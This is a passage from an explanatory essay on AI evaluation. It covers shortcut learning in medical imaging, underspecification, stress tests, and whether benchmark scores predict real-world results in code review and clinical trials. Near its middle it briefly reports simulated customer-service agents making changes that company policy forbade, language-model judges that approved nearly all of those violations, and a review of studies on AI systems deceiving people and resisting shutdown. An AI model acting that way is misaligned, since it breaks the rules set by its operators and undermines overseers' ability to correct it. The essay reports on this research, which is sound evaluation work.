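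| Average error falls, but error for one group or source rises | Shortcut | Balancing, or sources where the shortcut fails |

The same small dataset can separate the two possibilities in the third row. Suppose group B's average cost is $8,000 in the original records and $8,500 in the random sample, while its need is $10,000 according to the medical assessments. Then $500 of the error comes from who was in the original data and $1,500 from using cost as the label.

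Checking the label takes few people. Suppose the difference between a patient's need and recorded cost has a standard deviation of $5,000. By the usual rule for sample sizes, detecting an average difference of $2,000 takes about 7.84 × 5,000² / 2,000² = 49 patients from the group. A random sample of that size could reveal an error that would not show up in a million bills alone. Measuring the selection error takes far more people because total costs vary so much between patients.

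The method has two weaknesses. First, people who refuse to take part can skew the small sample too, so the developer has to try harder to recruit them than a typical online survey would. Second, the method requires a better measure. Medicine often has one, but people may disagree about what counts as a better measure of good writing or a helpful answer.

The algebra settles what more data can do in principle, but people who favour larger datasets can still argue that, in most real systems, the errors that matter are the ones more data removes. To test this, researchers could choose a range of tasks for which a costly, trusted measure exists and give three teams the same budget for each task. One team would buy as many ordinary labels as possible, another would buy ordinary labels from more varied sources, and the third would buy far fewer labels from the trusted measure. The researchers would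 then score all three systems against the trusted measure on people chosen at random, and repeat the comparison with larger budgets.

If the first two teams kept getting closer to the trusted measure as the budgets grew, the case for scale would be strong even where the labels are imperfect. If their scores levelled off while the third team's kept improving, developers would do better to spend money on labels. Language models would be a good first test, with quick preference ratings as the ordinary labels and answers that experts have checked line by line as the costly ones.

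## Can designed tests find the gap before release?

A developer who suspects that a system has learned a shortcut can run a *stress test* before the system is used on real patients. They build cases in which the shortcut and the intended concept lead to different answers, then see which answer the system gives.

### Separating two explanations

Suppose a company trains a network to find skin cancer in photographs, and it classifies 95% of the held-out photographs correctly. The company wants to claim that the network recognises cancer. But doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that worries them, so the network might only be detecting ink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that this has happened with a real network.

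The table shows how a network that detects only ink would do on 1,000 held-out photographs.

| | Ink in the photograph | No ink |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 475 photographs, all right | 25 photographs, all wrong |
| Harmless mole | 25 photographs, all wrong | 475 photographs, all right |

It gets 950 right, or 95%. A network that really recognises cancer, and makes mistakes equally often in every cell, could also get 950 right, so the overall score can't help the company choose between the two explanations.

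The explanations predict different results on the 50 photographs that show an unmarked cancer or a marked harmless mole. An ink detector gets none of these right, while a cancer detector gets 47 or 48. The company should therefore collect more photographs of both kinds. Even 20 would be enough, since an ink detector would get about 0 right and a cancer detector about 19.

A real network may well use both features. One that is right 99% of the time when ink and cancer agree, and 19% of the time when they disagree, also scores 95% overall:

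0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95

The company would then have to either retrain the network on photographs without ink and test it again, or narrow its claim to cancers that a doctor has already marked, which would make the network far less useful. If the network passes, the company can rule out ink as a shortcut, but not others, such as the rulers that doctors place beside large moles.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

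Detecting ink raises the held-out score, so training reinforces it. D'Amour and colleagues studied cases in which good and bad models score equally well on held-out data, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of

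β − 1/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But the model's equations put the peak at about 30% of the population infected at once in the first version and under 5% in the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would barely help to choose between them.

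D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in neural networks by training the same model many times, changing little except the random numbers used in training. They checked that the versions had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests on all of them. If the training data favoured a wrong feature, every version should fail in much the same way. Large differences between versions suggest that the data did not determine which features the model would rely on.

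"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports tests of 50 versions of one ImageNet classifier that differed only in the random seed used for training. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The versions with the best held-out scores were not reliably better on the pixelated copies. On new photographs of objects in unusual positions, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, so the seed mattered much less there.

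The medical results are less dramatic. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007). Two versions gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four camera types used in training, but their reliability clearly differed for the unfamiliar one. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy within skin types, but this evidence is weak. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types analysed (p = 0.03), and four such comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time.

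For language, the researchers trained 100 versions of a model based on BERT, an older language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. On held-out data, the versions' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", then did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each profession in some versions, but only 0.3 in others. The held-out scores did little to predict which versions relied most on gender.

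These results are compatible with the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found between scores on old and new tests, because their models ranged from very weak to very strong, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same score. A developer can use the held-out score to reject weak models, then use stress tests to choose among the good ones with almost no loss of accuracy.

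### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A test at a new site can reveal shortcuts that work only at the old one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sites but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

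Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. The network could therefore predict pneumonia by recognising the hospital, the shortcut that Compton and colleagues described. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A subgroup check would have exposed the problem without any data from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Both are well below the 0.931 it scored on the two combined, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when every patient comes from the same one. Such a check takes almost no extra work, yet Hutchinson and colleagues rarely saw results broken down by group in the 200 papers they read.

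Zech and colleagues then created the shortcut on purpose. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
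| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut became more useful, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The experiment is still strong evidence because the researchers controlled the suspected cause.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly.

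DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. To test other explanations for the drop, they tried simpler networks, which did no better. The drop also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant was not the cause.

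They then tested one suspected shortcut directly. X-rays carry small markers that show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Since any edit might disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four of these swaps had as large an effect.

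Testing at a new hospital won't catch a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-ray was taken from about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men were more likely to test positive everywhere, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass.

### Changing only the evidence

A more direct test changes the one thing that should decide the answer. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, worked with 219 images that each showed a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel. They used editing software to fill in the lesion so that it seemed to disappear, then asked AI models a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" They also made a control image by filling in an area of the same shape elsewhere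 and leaving the lesion alone. The answer should change for the erased image but not for the control. Their measure is

share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"

and they count a referral to a doctor as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. So does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing.

Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, correctly classified 83% to 89% of the original lesion images. But they also reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased, and they scored between 0.27 and 0.47 on the measure. None reported a lesion in a blank grey image. A tester who had tried only blank images might have concluded that the models' answers depended on the lesion, when they often depended on the rest of the picture.

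Test cases can be faulty too, because the software may leave part of a lesion visible. When specialists reviewed 36 of the erased images, they accepted only 20. The models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on those 20, so poor editing doesn't explain the result, although the sample is small.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited in this way. It detected a lesion in only 9.6% of the images where one had been erased, and still classified 85% of the originals correctly. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited images, each pair from one patient's colonoscopy, with a polyp in only one image. It did no better than the model they had started from. They got better results on unedited pairs, including pairs from a new hospital, only after adding unedited images to the training data.

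Testers can also swap the whole image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same finding and change if not. Four systems kept 74% to 82% of their correct answers when the finding matched, but changed only 48% to 60% when it didn't. Another system received the X-rays but answered "yes" to every question.

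### Taking the image away

A control test removes the information a correct answer is supposed to need. If the score stays high, the system must be getting its answers from something else. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical questions that each came with one. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

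A written description of a patient can be enough for a diagnosis, so this doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Guessing would get 20% of these right. GPT-5 got 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without. GPT-4o got 3.4% without them, mostly because it declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

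Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer choices with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make the questions easier, and GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% with the images, but it fell to 20% without them. The model had probably been relying on familiar combinations of questions and answer choices, some of which it may have memorised from the web.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks after the researchers removed the pictures. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions came from the same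 source as the training questions, so they contained the same clues.

The wording of a control test affects its result. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Testers who ask for a guess may therefore underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking in two. But luck accounts for much of the removal, because a model can guess correctly even when a question contains no clue to its answer. If three models guessed independently among five choices, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions.

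Editing out a specific clue gives better evidence. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 306 medical questions in which the right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. After they evened out the choices, models' accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong answers 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong answers less often, so the edits had not just made the questions harder in general. But the edits may also have made those wrong answers more believable. The researchers call their cleaned set of 1,000 questions "shortcut-mitigated" and don't claim it is free of shortcuts.

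### Failures nobody thought of

The main objection to designed tests is that they find only the failures somebody thought to look for. The X-ray studies partly support this. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards and stored the images with dark and light reversed. Networks could tell the two departments' images apart perfectly, but Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove known clues from COVID-19 X-rays, including large differences in patients' ages and everything outside the lungs. The networks could still tell the sources apart.

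The objection is weaker against tests that don't target a particular feature. Testing the model at a new hospital can expose any shortcut that works only at the old one. Removing the image from a question can reveal that the text contains clues to the answer, whatever they are. Developers can learn from these tests that something is wrong, but they still have to find the cause.

Automated search can help find shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They also trained a pair of networks to redraw COVID-19-negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative, which showed how the two sets differed. Both methods pointed to the markers and the edges of the images, and the saliency maps also pointed to the position of the patient's shoulders. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray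 to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose sharply. But the redrawing also changed the lungs, as the disease does, so someone with medical knowledge had to decide which differences were shortcuts. Janizek told the Allen School that such problems become clear only after looking at many images.

People trying to break a system also find problems that earlier tests missed, as ChatGPT's first users and the programming contestants who wrote "hacks" did.

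Developers can also review a random sample of real cases, which doesn't require them to guess what might go wrong. But the sample may be too small to catch rare failures, as with the Utah acne pilot, and the reviewer has to recognise the failures it does contain. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which AI agents could change bookings and orders. Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent made a change that company policy forbade. A language model that judged the conversations approved at least 10 of the 11.

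A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a company reviewing real conversations would not have. A stronger language model also caught all 11 once Im gave it the policy, but it then rejected most of the conversations the agents had handled correctly.

Some failures are too dangerous to test under realistic conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours such as deceiving people and resisting shutdown, in systems available up to mid-2025. None provided strong evidence that its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues argue that for the most dangerous behaviours, such evidence may be impossible to get responsibly.

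### Estimating what testers miss

These examples show that searches can turn up surprises, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many faults remained. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution could work here. Suppose two teams test the same system separately. Team A finds 20 faults and team B finds 15, including 10 that A also found. B found half of A's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at

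20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five unfound. The true number could be much higher if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as people with similar training probably do.

For a stronger check, the organisers could plant shortcuts in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates, confirm that the system had learned them, and then ask testers who had not been told about them to examine the system. The share of planted shortcuts that the testers found would measure how well they search. But planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones, so the organisers should also publish the testers' full list of faults before release and compare it with the failures that hospitals report over the following year. The most useful figure would be the share of serious failures that were missing from the list.

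## Do test scores predict results in use?

A system can score well, pass every stress test its developers devise, and still disappoint the people who use it. A buyer might hope that a system that solves 60% of test problems will solve 60% of real ones, or at least that it will do better at work than one that solves 50%. Most trials instead measure whether people do better with the system than without it. Rankings that carry over from one test set to another don't establish any of these things, because they are based only on test results.

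### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it solves the problem. In the projects themselves, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

METR compared the two standards in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

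Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34% of problems, its adjusted score would be

34% / 68% = 50%

Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, but others didn't solve the original problem or broke other code.

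The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At 95% confidence, the true figure is between about 55% and 81%. METR's unadjusted results imply that the models satisfied the grader about 58% of the time and the maintainers about 23% of the time. The adjusted shortfall could therefore be from 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

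The evidence that the shortfall is growing is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would revise a change after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. So METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It warns against reading the benchmark score as the share of real problems an agent can solve unaided. METR also thinks the shortfall makes the slowdown in its first trial with developers slightly less surprising.

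### Medical advice for the public

A model's correct answer is of little use if it doesn't reach the person who needs it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants worked from scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. Three doctors had written ten of these. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

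When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using AI, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

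The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Participants missed some correct answers because they left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants also struggled to choose between the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. The conditions participants then listed were right only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

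Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models usually beat the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

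The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

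The simulation clearly didn't replace the trial. If simulated patients were a good guide, people would do about 10 points better on scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better, so a graph of people's scores against simulated patients' scores would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition. The margins of error are wide because each model had only ten scenarios.

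Training a model for a specific trial may not solve this problem. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested whether language models trained on related studies and a small pilot sample could predict the results of two trials, in Ghana and Sweden. The models did not reproduce how the interventions changed people's behaviour. Nor did they make the trials' estimates more precise than a simple regression on four items did.

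Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were imagining an illness, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully or be too frightened to do so. The three models in the study date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip the stage at which a patient has to describe what they are experiencing. A newer model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions, but it might be better at asking about it, a skill that a benchmark can't measure if it supplies the full case.

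### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to work with or without leading AI models. Both groups could use the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

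AI may have had smaller benefits. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant in the main analysis. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Most forecasters had expected much more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

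| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks. If each person had a 27% chance of completing them, a result that low would occur about once in a million trials. But with four successes in the AI group and five in the other, the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled a small chance of success.

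AI helped novices a great deal when the task was to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices with AI.

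Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so differences between the models probably don't explain the contrast. A person can copy a model's answer into a form, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. But the studies also differed in participants and scoring, so they can't show how much of the contrast comes from the physical work.

### Better notes in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI tool on a much larger scale. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and interrupts only when it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits and compares those where the clinician had the tool with those where the clinician did not. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

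Independent physicians who read the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians surveyed said the tool had improved the care they gave. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

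A randomised trial at Penda then measured patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. The clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of the other clinicians, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients.

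The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The adjusted result wasn't statistically significant either, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

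The trial's adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

patients per group, even if patients of the same clinician were no more alike than other patients. The trial had fewer than half that many. A benefit of this size would still be well worth having, because the model cost about four cents per patient. That comes to $8 for each failure prevented, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the system. So the trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that the tool is useless.

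Notes can also improve more than care does. A tool that asks for missing details may lead clinicians to examine patients more thoroughly or only to write more down, and someone reading the notes afterwards can't always tell which happened. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

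The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

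Abaluck and colleagues found that the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. These were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of grader matters, because both sets of physicians were judging the same kind of revision. The examining physician's opinion is also a proxy, but it draws on information missing from the notes and can be partly checked against the laboratory tests. The health workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have been less careful about which advice they accepted.

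### Screening and warning systems

Systems that predate language models had similar trouble. Google built a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) describes its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Some patients then had to travel to see a specialist.

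The American company Epic sold hospitals a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level they tested, the system missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

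AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden has gone much better. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

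The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse than normal screening if the whole interval lay below 1.20, which it did. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the interval includes 1.

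Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 missed cases with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for other benefits is stronger. According to the university, AI support led to 29% more cancers being found at screening and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

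Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. These percentages and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening caught about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. If screening with AI had caught the same 338 but left 93 interval cancers, as many as without AI, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest came from having fewer interval cancers.

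Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so finding them isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial has not shown that AI saves lives. But a health service short of radiologists can cut their workload by almost half without an apparent loss of safety, which is a good outcome in itself.

### Trials of newer models

Four new leading models came out during the trial with laboratory novices, according to a METR essay by a researcher who helped run it. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, November 2026) reports a trial that still used GPT-4o. Fifteen clinical experts rated four models' answers to questions from dialysis patients, and GPT-4o scored highest. The researchers then built two chatbots with it and tested them on 45 patients. Neither chatbot significantly reduced patients' need for information compared with standard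 care, but such a small trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which patients were less uncertain and made better use of health services after using an AI symptom checker. This result is more favourable than Bean and colleagues', but a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

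Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true stop rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

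None of the randomised trials described above tested a model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models might well do better in all of them, but a higher benchmark score can't confirm this, because high scores often didn't lead to better results in these trials.

### Why some scores carry over

The studies differ in who acts on the AI's output and in what the cheaper measure leaves out.

| Study | AI tested | Who acts on the output | What the cheaper measure leaves out |
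|---|---|---|---|
| METR's code review | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Project maintainers | Code quality and damage to other code |
| Bean and colleagues | Models from 2024 | Members of the public | Describing symptoms and choosing between suggestions |
| Hong and colleagues | Models from mid-2025 | Novices | Practical skill |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Trained clinicians | Whether patients recover |
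| Gommers and colleagues | A system in use in 2021–22 | Specialist radiologists | Cancers that appear after screening |

The mammography system had the advantage of doing the same job in use as in testing, which was to find signs of cancer in an image. Nobody had to describe anything to it. Its output also went to specialists, who could look at the same image and disagree. Members of the public had no comparable way to check a model's medical suggestions.

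Expertise alone isn't enough, since Penda's clinicians were also trained. An expert panel reviewed the clinicians' responses to 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. It judged 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but found that the clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore them were justified in only 28% of cases. Better decisions may also have been unable to improve the main outcome much, because treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups.

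Feedback from users can make results in use better or worse than a test suggests. METR's review probably underestimates what coding agents could achieve with a maintainer's feedback, because the agents had no chance to respond to any. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study could ask as many questions as they liked and still did badly. Feedback is more useful when the person giving it can recognise a mistake, as a maintainer can with code.

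The grader's omissions seem to explain the most. In the code review and the Nigerian study, better-informed judges did not approve the same work that other judges approved. The other explanations are less certain because they come from comparing a few studies that differ in many ways.

### Testing whether scores predict outcomes

Most of these trials compared one AI system with none. They can show whether that system helped, but not whether a system with a higher score would have helped more. To find that out, researchers would have to give people several systems with widely different scores and measure the same outcome for each.

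Bean and colleagues compared three models, which is too few to show whether scores predict outcomes. If scores had no connection with outcomes, three models would still finish in the predicted order one time in six, while six models would do so one time in 720. A convincing study would randomly assign people to one of six or more systems or to a control group, and repeat this for several kinds of work, such as medical advice and programming. The researchers would publish each system's benchmark score and predicted outcome before the study began.

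METR's essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks that companies rely on between trials. The trial with laboratory novices cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one of the leading biology benchmarks, so the essay describes finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. It also says that trials can underestimate AI because participants may not yet know how to use it well. In the novice trial, 40% of the participants with AI never showed it an image.

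Researchers could test whether scores predict results in use by training some participants thoroughly to use the systems, then checking whether higher-scoring systems help them more. If scores predicted outcomes for trained users but not for others, the benchmarks would be measuring a real capability that most people can't yet use. If scores predicted outcomes for both groups, and also for systems released after the study, buyers could reasonably rely on them between trials. If scores didn't predict outcomes even for trained users, each important use would need its own trial.

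## Does a good proxy stay good once systems are trained on it?

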